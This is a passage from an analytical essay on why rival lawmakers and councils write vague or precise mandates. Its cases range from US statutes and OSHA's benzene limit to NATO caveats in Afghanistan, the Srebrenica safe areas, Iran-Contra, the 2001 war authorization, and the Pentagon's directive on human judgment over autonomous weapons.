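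To test who wins the contest, the two scholars needed a deliberately vague clause that many district judges had interpreted before any higher court ruled on its meaning. They couldn't rely on higher courts' decisions because the Supreme Court rarely interprets the same words twice, and there are too few appeals courts for statistical analysis.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors who sue for fraud to set out facts that give rise to a "strong inference" that the defendant had the necessary state of mind. Grundfest and Pritchard found that key figures in the legislative process, who represented opposed interest groups, had given inconsistent accounts of what the phrase meant. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 2007, when it decided that an inference of guilt must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

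The act also shows that a phrase vague enough to hold a majority together in Congress may not win over a president who expects to dislike the result. Republicans controlled both chambers in 1995, and President Clinton vetoed the bill, partly because he thought the clause would block investors with good cases. Congress overrode the veto.

### What the drafters report

Vague wording may result from haste rather than the strategy scholars see in it. Two studies asked the people who write the bills, who are in a better position to know.

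For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), Nourse and Schacter interviewed 18 lawyers, 16 on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two in the Senate's professional drafting office. The lawyers described drafting that ranged from careful work by several staff members to sentences written at the last minute on the Senate floor. They valued clear text but said that the pressures of time and compromise made ambiguity inevitable. Nourse and Schacter conclude that legislators care more about acting and reaching agreement than about the clarity that courts prize. The sample was small, and the committee was unusual because almost all its staff were lawyers.

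*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman 2013) reports a survey that asked 137 congressional staff members the same 171 questions in 2011 and 2012. The sample covered 26 committees and was split almost evenly between the parties and between the chambers. Republicans then held the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, so the staff were drafting for a divided Congress.

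When asked why statutes contain ambiguities, 99 percent of the staff surveyed said that the need for consensus was a reason, 93 percent named the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time, and 91 percent a wish to let an agency decide. These answers confirm that compromise wording exists but don't show how common it is, because the staff said only whether each reason ever applies, and nearly everyone said yes to all four.

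The answers about which gaps the drafters want agencies to fill are more informative.

| Kind of gap | Share who said drafters intend agencies to fill it |
|---|---|
| Details of implementation | 99% |
| Matters within the agency's expertise | 93% |
| Questions of major economic significance | 38% |
| Questions of major political significance | 33% |
| Major policy questions | 28% |

Most of these drafters said that elected officials want to settle major questions themselves, whereas many scholars had assumed that Congress is happy to pass its hardest questions to someone else. One drafter said, "The political sensitivity of an issue drives the legislative branch to more specificity." Another said that drafters can be less precise where there is more consensus.

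That can be true even though 99 percent blamed ambiguity on the need for consensus. Legislators who agree on what they want can leave the details to an agency they trust, while those who disagree want to limit the agency's discretion and succeed when one side has the votes. When neither side does, "sometimes you have to punt," as one of the staff put it. On this account, conflict makes legislators want precise text but also makes it harder for them to get it. Cowburn and colleagues found a similar pattern in the laws themselves, where conflict was associated with more precise wording in general but vaguer wording in bills that had to pass.

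Gluck and Bressman also asked how often unified or divided party control of Congress and the White House is relevant to whether drafters intend an agency to fill gaps. Forty percent of respondents said always or often, 36 percent said sometimes, and 22 percent said rarely or never. Thirteen volunteered that drafters take a longer view because administrations change. Eight said that the reputation of the agency and its staff mattered more than the president's party. Party distrust is therefore a common but far from universal influence on drafting.

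This evidence comes from staff members describing their own work, and they cannot speak for the several hundred legislators who vote. Manning (2015), in an essay on the survey, finds it illuminating but no reason to stop doubting that Congress has a single intention. Those doubts are especially well founded for a deliberate compromise, since the majority that passed the text had at least two intentions.

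### "To the extent feasible"

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, when Democrats held both chambers and Richard Nixon, a Republican, was president. The act requires the Secretary of Labor, when limiting toxic substances at work, to choose the standard that best ensures that no employee will suffer material harm to health, even after a working life of exposure. Congress qualified this requirement with the words "to the extent feasible."

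An early version of the bill that became the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 did not include the phrase "to the extent feasible." Senators added it and then reworked the sentence after Peter Dominick, a Republican, objected that the sentence seemed to promise workplaces without any hazards. In the final text, a union could point to the promise that no employee would suffer material impairment of health, and an employer could point to "feasible." But "feasible" could mean that the technology exists, that the industry could pay to comply and survive, or that the benefits are worth the cost, and these meanings lead to very different limits.

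The difference became important in 1978, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to one. No safe level of exposure was known, so the agency believed it had to set the limit as low as technology and the industry's survival allowed. Producers replied that the agency had to show that the benefits bore a reasonable relation to the cost. An appeals court struck the limit down, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

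The five justices who struck down the limit disagreed about why. Justice Stevens and two others relied mainly on a different section, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety. They held that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the existing level, so they did not need to decide what "feasible" meant. Justice Powell thought that the agency also had to weigh costs against benefits. The four dissenters would have upheld the limit. Scalia, in *A Note on the Benzene Case*, complained that the "three-one-one-four" split settled only whether this one regulation was valid. Ten years after the act passed in 1970, unions and employers could both still claim it as a victory.

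Justice Rehnquist provided the fifth vote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. In a separate opinion, he reviewed the sentence's drafting history and concluded that Congress had never decided the central question of whether to accept some deaths because preventing them would cost too much. He called the feasibility requirement a "legislative mirage" that some members saw and others did not, and that took whatever shape the viewer wanted. He argued that elected legislators have to make such choices themselves, so the sentence was an unconstitutional delegation as it applied to benzene.

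No other justice joined that opinion. Rehnquist's history is persuasive evidence that legislators read the clause differently, but weaker evidence that they knowingly agreed to leave it open, and he allowed that Congress might have passed the choice on unintentionally. His remedy would fall hardest on laws that parties can pass only by leaving something open. If courts struck down every such clause, legislators would sometimes write a clearer one and sometimes pass no law at all.

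A year later, in a case about cotton dust, five justices settled that "feasible" meant "capable of being done," so the agency did not have to show that the benefits of a limit justified its cost. In 1987 the agency reissued the limit of one part per million, this time with findings about the risk.

The unions' reading largely prevailed in the end, but the vague phrase does not seem to have given the agency wide discretion in the meantime. The old benzene limit of 10 parts per million stayed in force for nine more years while judges and officials worked out what the act allowed. Epstein and O'Halloran imagined a clause setting the limit at one part per million by statute, which would have avoided the delay. But Congress would have had to agree on that limit, and then on one for every other chemical.

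### Coalition partners who don't leave it open

Research on coalition governments points mostly against the idea that parties tend to settle for vague words when they need each other's consent. If the idea were right, vague wording should be common in coalitions.

A minister in a coalition usually drafts the bills in the ministry's own field, and the other governing parties have to live with the result. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg studied such bills in several European parliaments and found that coalition partners use the legislature to police each other. Parliament changes a government bill more when the coalition parties are further apart on its subject, particularly where committees have the power and expertise to examine bills closely. Heike Klüver, Hanna Bäck and Svenja Krauss describe the agreements that parties negotiate when they form a government as control devices. They found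 that parties settle policy in more detail in these agreements where they disagree and have more reason to fear what a partner's minister might do.

The harbour bet helps explain why these parties don't just choose a phrase that suits everyone. They already know who will interpret it. If a Green party and a Liberal party agree on "reasonable" limits for factory emissions and the Liberals hold the environment ministry, the Greens can guess what "reasonable" will mean, so they have good reason to demand a number. Coalition talks can last weeks or months, which gives the parties more time than legislators facing a shutdown on Friday. They also expect to work together for years.

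This evidence, like the length of labour laws, doesn't rule out vague wording in the most disputed clauses. Martin and Vanberg measured how much parliament changed each bill, and an amendment can make a clause vaguer or more precise. But partners often write more text when they have time, expertise and a good idea of who will apply it.

### Who fills the gap after *Loper Bright*

Since *Loper Bright*, American judges rather than agencies usually have the last word on what a vague statute means. Under the old rule, an opposition party that controlled the legislature knew that the president's reading of a vague clause would probably prevail at first, but it could hope to reverse that reading after winning the White House. Now a court's reading is likely to last through several presidencies, so each party has more to gain or lose from a single decision. An opposition that trusts the courts more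 than the president should be more willing than before to accept a vague phrase. One that trusts neither should insist on detail, and the president's own party may now want detail as well.

Gluck and Bressman's survey, conducted when *Chevron* deference was secure, gives some idea of how drafters might react to less deference. Eighty-two percent of the staff knew *Chevron* by name, far more than knew the other rulings on deference. Thirty-two of them said it led them to write more specifically to control agencies, while nine said it made them more comfortable leaving things vague. With less deference, the first group has less reason to worry about vague wording. But most of the staff denied that *Chevron* was why they left statutes ambiguous. The need for consensus and the lack of time remain, so there is little reason to expect the wording to change much.

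Drafters can still leave a decision to the agency. In the survey, 88 percent said that a grant of power to make formal rules is always or often relevant to whether they intend an agency to fill gaps. An explicit grant now does more to give the agency that authority than an ambiguous noun does, but it is harder to agree on because both parties can see which of them is going to win.

Robinson had proposed the legislators themselves as a third interpreter. Courts would defer to any reasonable reading on which all of a bill's original sponsors and co-sponsors agreed. This could work well for an oversight such as "personal privacy," but it would do little for a compromise between rival sponsors who chose their wording because they could not agree on a reading.

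In wartime the president's chain of command usually interprets the mandate, so an opposition that accepts the phrase "serious threat" should expect the president's interpretation to apply. The opposition might still accept the phrase if the alternative were no patrol.

### More agency activity under gridlock

Agencies can also gain freedom without a vague compromise, when a divided legislature cannot agree on how to stop them. In Kentucky in 2012, Governor Steve Beshear, a Democrat, began ordering state agencies to carry out the federal Affordable Care Act by setting up an insurance exchange and expanding Medicaid. The Republican majority in the state Senate objected, but a bill to require the legislature's approval died in the Democratic House, and a state court held that the health secretary already had the necessary authority. Boushey and McGrath describe the episode in *The Gift of Gridlock*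 (2015), an early version of their study of state rulemaking. The statutes had not changed, but because Democrats controlled the House, the governor could use his authority under them without fear that the legislature would take it away.

In the published version, *Does Partisan Conflict Lead to Increased Bureaucratic Policymaking?* (2020), Boushey and McGrath compared each state with itself over time and found that agencies proposed and adopted 3 to 7 percent more rules when different parties held the two chambers. The increase was mostly in states where the legislature had weak powers to review rules. The early version had estimated 11 to 14 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and even the higher estimate is modest.

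Vaguer laws might account for some of the increase, because agencies need more rules to fill in a loose statute. The early version of Boushey and McGrath's paper controlled for the number of bills a state enacted, which does not measure how precise those bills were. The pattern across states still favours their own explanation, because the extra rules appear mainly where legislatures are bad at blocking them. That would be surprising if vague new laws explained the whole increase.

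*Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy* (Palus and Yackee, 2017) similarly finds that agencies across the 50 states had less policy discretion when the political branches and agency leaders were aligned. The ally principle predicts the reverse, but a united government may find it easier to correct its agencies, even if it trusts them more.

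## What divided authorities have written for human forces

Governments write fewer mandates for soldiers than for welfare agencies, and they keep many of the military ones secret. The evidence consists of a comparison of 16 national contingents in Afghanistan, some data on UN missions, and a few well-documented texts. This body of evidence is small, but it bears more directly than any study of Medicaid on how rivals write rules about whom a force may shoot.

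### National limits in Afghanistan

NATO took over the International Security Assistance Force in Afghanistan in 2003. Governments that lent it troops could restrict how those troops were used, and soldiers called these restrictions caveats. A caveat might forbid troops to leave their region, join offensive operations, or fire unless fired upon. One officer in each contingent held a "red card" and could tell the NATO commander that the contingent would not take part in an operation. NATO knew of 50 to 80 caveats, and governments had others that they never wrote down.

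In *Comparing Caveats* (2012), Saideman and Auerswald tried to explain why some contingents had many more restrictions than others. They expected coalition governments to impose more, because a party reluctant to send troops can demand conditions for its consent. A president or the leader of a single-party cabinet can decide alone, so they expected the restrictions in those cases to depend on that leader's views.

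For every country with more than 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009, they scored the caveats as tight, medium or loose, based mostly on geographic restrictions and limits on offensive operations. They also interviewed about 85 officials and officers.

| Type of government | Tight | Medium | Loose by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Denmark |
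| President, single-party majority or minority cabinet | Romania, Spain | Australia | Canada, France, Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Only one of the eight coalitions left its troops largely free, compared with five of the eight other governments. With so few countries, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time.

Two countries are also hard to place. Australia had a coalition until 2007, and Turkey's ended in 2002, before NATO took over the force. If Turkey moves to the second row, three of seven coalitions had tight caveats, as did three of the nine other governments, which is a small difference. Still, coalitions seldom gave their troops a free hand, while some leaders who could decide alone did so and others imposed tight caveats.

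Germany is the clearest case of tight limits. The Bundestag, its parliament, must approve each deployment and renew it every year. The mandates for Afghanistan capped troop numbers and kept soldiers largely in the north, although the defence minister could let them leave temporarily. Germany also added remarks to NATO's rules of engagement, prohibiting its soldiers from using lethal force "unless an attack is taking place or is imminent." They therefore could not fire at attackers who had begun to retreat. German trainers stayed behind when an Afghan battalion they were training went to fight in another region.

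Ministers and officials wrote much of this detail, partly to anticipate what members of the Bundestag would tolerate. The restrictions on offensive operations and on operating at night were not in the Bundestag's mandates, so someone who read only the mandates would have thought German troops freer than they were. In 2009 the defence minister relaxed some of these restrictions, and members of the defence committee were surprised to learn of it in July.

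Canada loosened its fairly tight caveats without changing the law. Until 2005, its commanders had to ask Ottawa before any operation with a significant risk of civilian damage, and an answer could take a day or more. Rick Hillier, a Canadian general who commanded the NATO force in Afghanistan in 2004, found Canadian troops so hard to use that he called them "CAN'T BATs," a pun on the usual abbreviation for a Canadian battalion. He became head of Canada's armed forces in 2005 and lifted most of the restrictions. David Fraser, who led the Canadians in Afghanistan during their heaviest fighting in 2006, said that everything he did there was "notification, not approval."

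Canada had minority governments from 2004, and the opposition parties secured an end date for the mission, 2011, but they were too divided to agree on how the troops should fight. Saideman and Auerswald conclude that a party can ask for restrictions when a minority government needs its votes to act, but that if the opposition parties have to unite to impose a restriction, their disagreement prevents it.

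In France the president decides how to use troops abroad. Jacques Chirac kept the regular troops in Kabul, where there was little fighting, and Nicolas Sarkozy, who replaced him in 2007, sent a battalion to a more dangerous area in the east. The French parliament was gaining influence over foreign operations in the same period, so if limits depended simply on how many people had a say, they would have become tighter.

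Public opinion does not explain the pattern well. Average support for the mission was similarly low in Poland (21 percent) and Turkey (18 percent), but Polish troops had loose caveats and Turkish troops had tight ones. The scores are also less reliable than they look in the table, since many rules of engagement were classified and the scoring relied on press reports and conversations. *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), a later book by the same two scholars, Auerswald and Saideman, draws on more than 250 interviews and reaches a similar conclusion about coalitions.

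These results fit poorly with the consent prediction, because the need for agreement produced limits. This is probably because the reluctant party was content with no deployment at all, so the other parties had to accept restrictions to get its consent. In the bargaining over Iraq in 2007, the president wanted the troops to be unrestricted, and Congress had to drop a restriction to get his signature. Needing a veto player's consent moves the text toward what that player wants, which may be less discretion as easily as more.

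### "To deter attacks": the safe areas in Bosnia

War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992, and Bosnian Serb forces besieged several mostly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) towns. In April 1993 the UN Security Council demanded that all sides treat one of these towns, Srebrenica, as a "safe area," and in May it added Sarajevo and four others. The Council gave the UN's peacekeepers no power to enforce these demands. UN officials told the peacekeepers' commander that the April resolution did not oblige his troops to protect anyone.

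A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members disagreed about what to do next. Pakistan and Venezuela wanted the Council to reverse the Serb conquests by force and to lift an arms embargo that kept the Bosnian government from buying weapons. The United States also wanted to lift the embargo and use air strikes. Britain and France, which had troops in Bosnia, opposed lifting it. In May France proposed giving the peacekeepers the express task of "ensuring the security of the safe areas," with a right to use force.

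The Council adopted Resolution 836 on June 4, 1993, by thirteen votes to none, with Pakistan and Venezuela abstaining. The resolution extended the peacekeepers' mandate to enable them "to deter attacks against the safe areas" and "to occupy some key points on the ground." It authorized them, "acting in self-defence," to take necessary measures, including force, in response to bombardments of the safe areas or armed incursions into them. It also let member states support the peacekeepers with air power. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), an official inquiry into the fall of Srebrenica, opens its chapter on the safe-area resolutions with a section whose heading includes the words "The lowest common denominator." The report stresses that the drafters deliberately avoided the words "protect" and "defend."

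The clause on force is hard to read without making some of its words nearly redundant. Suppose Serb guns shell a market in a safe area and no peacekeeper is in danger. If "acting in self-defence" limits the peacekeepers to protecting themselves, they may not fire back, and the permission to reply to bombardments adds almost nothing to their existing right of self-defence. If they may fire back, the words "acting in self-defence" add almost nothing.

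Council members interpreted Resolution 836 differently on the day they voted on it. Russia's representative declared that UN forces would now use all necessary means, including armed force, to stop any attack on the safe areas. Spain's representative spoke of "reinforced protection." The American representative called the resolution "an intermediate step - no more, no less," and China's thought safe areas might as well be tried for a time. Bosnia, which had no vote, complained that some sponsors wanted "diplomatic cover" for avoiding stronger measures. Such conflicting explanations are a sign of deliberate compromise, and few statutes show that sign as clearly as Resolution 836.

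The argument over the mandate's meaning continued in the debate over troop numbers. The peacekeepers' commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Secretary-General also offered a "light option" of about 7,600, which could not guarantee the defence of the safe areas and relied on the threat of air strikes. On June 18 the Council chose the light option. None of Resolution 836's sponsors initially offered any of the extra troops. UN officials concluded that the sponsors did not expect the peacekeepers to repel an attack, and that deterrence would come mainly from the peacekeepers' presence.

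Air strikes needed the agreement of both the UN commander and a NATO commander, an arrangement called the dual key, and the Secretary-General had to authorize their first use. NATO saw air power as a way to make the Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, but UN officials worried that the Serbs would retaliate against peacekeepers. After a mortar round killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market in February 1994, the Secretary-General asked NATO to prepare strikes. The UN commander in Bosnia opposed a wider use of air power, apparently because he feared it would draw the UN into the war.

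The overall UN commander had a military reason to keep some of the vagueness. He wrote criteria for using air power but did not want them published, because the Serbs could then attack just below the threshold. In the harbour, an attacker who knows that the patrol may fire only at boats within 200 metres can stop at 210. A force can avoid this problem by giving its commanders a precise rule in secret, but a legislature that debates in public finds that hard to do.

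In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica from a small Dutch battalion and murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys. At a conference twenty years later, former Dutch defence minister Joris Voorhoeve said air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Rupert Smith, who commanded the UN troops in Bosnia in 1995, blamed a lack of cooperation between soldiers and politicians that lasted until that August.

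At the end of that August NATO began a two-week bombing campaign against the Bosnian Serbs, relying on Resolution 836 for its authority. The same wording had allowed near inaction in July. This wide discretion belonged to the people who held the two keys and the governments that decided how many troops to send, not to the soldiers in Srebrenica. Firmer wording alone would probably not have saved the town. An order to "defend" Srebrenica would have required troops that the Council's members were unwilling to supply, which is probably why they avoided the word.

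### What the data on peacekeeping add

Resolution 836 is a single case, chosen here because it went so badly wrong. Allen and Yuen studied UN missions more generally in *The Politics of Peacekeeping*. They asked whether some missions give their commanders and officials more latitude than others because of what each conflict requires or because of what powerful states want. They found that powerful states do constrain missions, and that a mission's independence varies with the permanent members' own interests in the conflict. Differences among the permanent members' preferences also systematically affected how flexible missions were.

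This is good evidence that disagreement among the Council members who write a mandate matters, in addition to the needs of the conflict. It does not by itself favour either prediction, because rivals on the Council could respond to their differences by writing vaguer tasks or by agreeing only on a few narrow ones. Martin Binder, in a forum on the UN by Newton et al., cites the same research for the related point that permanent members with more similar preferences find it easier to agree on any mandate at all. The conflicts that divide the Council most may therefore produce no mandate to study, just as vetoed bills are missing from the studies of Congress.

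Hellmüller, Tan and Bara (2023), in *What is in a Mandate*, give some reason to expect divided authorities to write narrow mandates. They recorded which of 41 tasks the UN assigned to each of 113 missions between 1991 and 2020. They scored each task by ambition, with 1 for stopping violence, 2 for also trying to improve government, and 3 for addressing the causes of the conflict. A mission's score is the average over its tasks. The mission to Syria had only tasks that scored 1, while the mission to Mali had many that scored 3. Hellmüller, Tan and Bara attribute this difference to how united the Security Council was on each conflict.

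But the number of tasks is a poor measure of discretion. A mission whose only task is to secure the delivery of aid gets the lowest score whether or not its soldiers may use force to get through a roadblock. The Council may have agreed on less for Syria than for Mali and still have worded the Syria mandate more loosely or more tightly.

More than 60 percent of the missions kept the same tasks after their first year. The gridlock model predicts this stability for a text that so many states have to approve. Soldiers may therefore operate for years under a phrase chosen in a hurry.

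Some phrases also stay in use after the argument that produced them has ended. Since 1999 the Council has authorized the use of force in every large peacekeeping mission with several kinds of task, although its permanent members do not want the UN to become a military power. Political Violence at a Glance's *In the UN Security Council, Agreement, Not Discord, is the Norm* attributes this to "group preserving," a habit in which the permanent members care more about reaching and repeating an agreement than about its content. If so, some loose wording is used only because everyone accepted it last time.

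The agent can also influence the text of its mandate. Oksamytna and Lundgren (2021), in *Decorating the "Christmas Tree"*, compared the tasks that UN officials recommended for 19 missions with those the Council assigned. The officials and the Council wanted different things, and the Council dropped some of the proposed tasks, but it worked from a list drawn up by the organization that would carry out the mandate.

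### Separate restrictions and one agreed text

Each country set the tight caveats on its own troops in Afghanistan, while the loose resolution on Bosnia required agreement in the Security Council. Germany, for example, could keep its soldiers in the north without Poland's permission. To write "protect the safe areas" into Resolution 836, France needed enough other members to agree and no permanent member to veto it.

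Suppose three towns guard a harbour together, and each lends a boat. One town forbids its crew to fire first, another forbids its crew to go out at night, and the third keeps its boat inside the breakwater. Each town can set its limit without persuading the others, so a distrustful town can make its limit as tight and precise as it likes. If the towns must instead issue a single order for all three boats, each can block the rules the others want, and they may agree only on an instruction to take "necessary measures" for the safety of the harbour.

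Separate limits can severely restrict an operation that needs every contingent. If each of five contingents has an independent 80 percent chance of being free to join an operation, all five can join only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If the commander needs only one, one will almost always be available. This is why Hillier could work around the Canadians by using more flexible contingents. Caveats limit a commander most when there are few troops to spare, as there were in Afghanistan.

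Vague mandates and detailed limits can exist in the same mission. NATO's plan for Afghanistan, which all its members had to approve, "was written broadly enough to allow nations to opt in or out," according to an American officer whom Saideman and Auerswald quote. The common text was loose partly because each government could tighten it for its own troops. Governments also restricted their own soldiers in Bosnia. In September 1993 the UN commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion to relieve the Canadians in Srebrenica. The battalion's commander refused, on instructions from the Swedish government, and the Canadians had to stay until Dutch troops could take over in January.

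This distinction does not explain why the parties in a German coalition, who also had to agree on a single text, agreed on a fairly tight one. German troops stayed at home unless the Bundestag voted for the mandate, and everyone knew which ministry would apply it. The Security Council, by contrast, was dealing with a force that was already in Bosnia, and most of its members wanted to be seen to act. A single text is therefore most likely to be loose when the people writing it cannot agree on a limit but most of them would rather pass a loose one than nothing.

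American law offers much less room for separate restrictions. The House does not fund its own contingent of soldiers, so it cannot attach a caveat that binds only that contingent. Any limit must be in a single text that both chambers and normally the president accept.

### The CIA's "other functions"

The National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency. President Harry Truman was a Democrat and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, so he faced a united opposition legislature. The act gave the agency several specific duties, such as advising on intelligence and evaluating it. It also created the National Security Council, a committee of senior officials under the president, and let the council assign the agency "other functions and duties related to intelligence affecting the national security."

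The National Security Act of 1947 did not specifically authorize covert operations, which are actions abroad that a government conceals so that it can deny responsibility. The National Security Council nevertheless gave the CIA that authority in a top secret directive in December 1947, according to *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* by the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

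According to *The Idea of CIA as 'Rogue' Is an Illusion*, a Los Angeles Times opinion column, Defense Secretary James Forrestal had told Congress that the CIA's intelligence work would be purely analytical, but in September 1947 he ordered its director to begin covert operations in Europe. The director declined because the agency's lawyer had advised that the operations would exceed its mandate. Forrestal then made the lawyer revise his opinion.

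It is debatable whether secretly funding a political party in Italy is a function "related to intelligence," but the act left that decision to a council that the president chaired, and for many years hardly anyone outside the executive knew the question existed. In *Letter to Honorable John McClellan from Stansfield Turner*, Turner, who directed the agency in the late 1970s, based the case for covert action on the clause, the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs, and the argument that Congress had since ratified the agency's role.

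Truman's January 1946 directive setting up the agency's predecessor had already used the clause's phrase about "other functions and duties," which he and a committee of his officials would assign. The directive, which the CIA has published, also denied the new body police and law enforcement powers, and the act repeated that ban. Congress thus took both the loosest clause and one of the tightest from a text that the president had written alone. This history counts against reading the loose clause as a bargain between a Republican Congress and a Democratic president who could not agree on what the agency should do.

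According to notes on the legislative history in the CIA's *Nat. Sec. Act of 1947*, a House committee's report had recommended slightly different wording, with specific duties and "such other similar" ones. If the final act had included "similar," the agency's lawyer would have had a stronger objection, because overthrowing a government has little in common with evaluating reports about it.

The clause is therefore weak evidence that division makes texts vague, and better evidence of what later happens to a vague clause. By the logic of the harbour bet, an opposition that expected a fight over covert action should have refused a clause that let the president's council decide. Most members probably did not see the clause as disputed.

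### Nicaragua, from "purpose" to "effect"

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan authorized the CIA to support the Contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Democrats held the House, but any limit on that support also had to pass the Senate, which Reagan's fellow Republicans controlled.

Tom Harkin, a Democratic representative, proposed in December 1982 to ban aid to any group carrying out military activities in or against Nicaragua. Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, offered a milder substitute. It barred the CIA and the Defense Department from using money from a defence spending act to support such groups "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua" or provoking a military exchange between Nicaragua and Honduras. The House adopted it by 411 votes to 0, the Senate accepted it, and Reagan signed it.

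The unanimous vote on such a divisive question suggests that members understood the words differently. Opponents of the war could say that they had forbidden Reagan to overthrow the Sandinistas. The administration replied that its purpose was only to stop Nicaragua from sending arms to rebels in El Salvador, and it went on supporting the Contras. The Contras openly wanted to overthrow the government, but the limit could be read as applying only to the purpose of the Americans who paid them. On that reading, even a complete record of the weapons delivered would not have shown whether the CIA was complying, because compliance depended on why it delivered them.

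In December 1983, two months into the fiscal year, Congress then capped that year's aid at $24 million, a limit that required no inquiry into motives. In the spring of 1984 the press reported that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours, which angered Republicans as well as Democrats. That October Congress banned any spending "for the purpose or which would have the effect of" supporting military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. The ban covered the CIA, the Defense Department and any other "agency or entity" "involved in intelligence activities."

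Reagan signed this ban too, although it ended a programme he cared about. It was part of a large act that funded much of the government, and a veto would not have given the Contras any money. Many House Democrats were willing to let the aid lapse. They were in a much stronger position than the Democrats of 2007, most of whom would not cut off money for American troops.

The new wording closed the gap over purpose, so officials used a gap over which agencies the ban covered. The staff of the National Security Council, above all a marine officer named Oliver North, took over supplying the Contras. They raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and later used profits from secret arms sales to Iran. In 1985 the lawyer for a presidential oversight board concluded that the ban did not cover the council's staff, because the council was not an agency involved in intelligence activities.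 This was a bold reading, since Congress had set up the council in 1947 to direct the CIA, and Reagan's own executive order described it as the highest body guiding foreign intelligence.

The operation became public in late 1986. The majority on the congressional committees that investigated it rejected the lawyer's reading, while a Republican minority defended it. The officials' own conduct suggests that they had little confidence in that reading. When members of Congress asked in 1985 whether the council's staff was helping the Contras, the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied it.

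Both mechanisms appear in the series. In 1982 the need for agreement produced a phrase that left the CIA free to continue. By 1984 distrust had grown enough for even a split legislature to pass a ban, which tightly defined what officials could not do but was less exact about which officials it covered. The ban drove the programme out of the agency best equipped to run it and forced its organizers to look for money elsewhere, but it could not work as a limit until someone outside the executive found out what the staff was doing.

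### A broad grant without much disagreement

On September 14, 2001, three days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorized President George W. Bush to use military force. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. Bush could use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks or harboured those who did. The authorization did not limit where he could fight or for how long.

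This was divided government by the usual definition. Republicans held the House and the presidency, and Democrats had controlled the Senate since June, when a Republican senator left his party. But the parties wanted nearly the same thing and knew very little about what the war would require, which explains the authorization's loose text better than divided control does. In the distrust model, a small bias and great uncertainty both widen discretion. Laws on defence leave the executive more discretion than most laws do anyway. A study that recorded only party control would count the authorization as support for the consent prediction, because it was a loose text from a split legislature.

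Even then, Congress narrowed the White House's first draft, which would also have authorized force to "deter and pre-empt" future terrorism or aggression, even if it had no link to the September attacks. Members of both parties thought this too open-ended and removed it from the grant of authority. The resulting grant limited whom the president could fight but let him choose how.

"All necessary and appropriate force" is worded much like the "necessary measures" of Resolution 836, though agreement was nearly unanimous on the first and disputed on the second. The important difference was who applied the words. In Bosnia two organizations with different aims both had to approve the use of force, and for long periods very little happened. In the United States one person, the president, both determined who the enemy was and commanded the force.

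Later presidents stretched the limit Congress had negotiated. They read the 2001 authorization as covering forces associated with al-Qaeda, a phrase it does not contain, and relied on it to use force in Yemen, Somalia and elsewhere. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on it to fight the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq but had since broken with al-Qaeda's leaders. By then many members of Congress wanted a narrower authorization, but they could not agree on a text. The 2001 authorization has no expiry date, so a president who wants to keep it can veto a replacement, and the veto stands if just over a third of either chamber supports it.

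## Rules written so far for AI in armed forces

Rules on military AI cover how much a person must be involved when a machine selects or fires at a target, a narrower subject than that of the 2001 authorization. The most important American rule is a Pentagon directive that the department can change on its own. Congress has mostly added reporting requirements, although a Senate committee proposed firmer limits in 2026. All of these texts are written for forces that people command and in which AI is a tool, so none of them is a charter for an AI-operated force.

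### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that their design allow commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The 2023 version still applied in the summer of 2026, when committees in both chambers of Congress wrote bills to codify or change it.

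The directive sets a vague limit by requiring "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Suppose the harbour patrol buys an armed drone boat. One officer watches each approaching vessel on a screen and approves every shot. Another sends the boat out at dusk with instructions to sink anything without lights, and leaves it unsupervised. Both have exercised some judgment, but the directive does not settle whether the second officer has exercised enough. American diplomats explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and situation, and that the phrase does not require manual control.

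The requirement also concerns what the weapon's design allows, so a weapon with an effective override button could satisfy it even if the crew never monitored the screen.

Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. If the officer had told the drone boat to guard the harbour mouth until dawn, it could not chase a suspect vessel out to sea at noon without asking an operator. Anyone with the orders and the boat's log could check whether it had complied.

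The directive also requires three senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. These rules are precise about who must approve a weapon, but they do not define how much human judgment is enough.

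The department therefore interprets its own limit. In a letter to the armed services committees, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group ARI complained that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time "with no vote in Congress." Since December 2023 the department has had to notify Congress of changes to the directive, but it can do so up to 30 days after making them.

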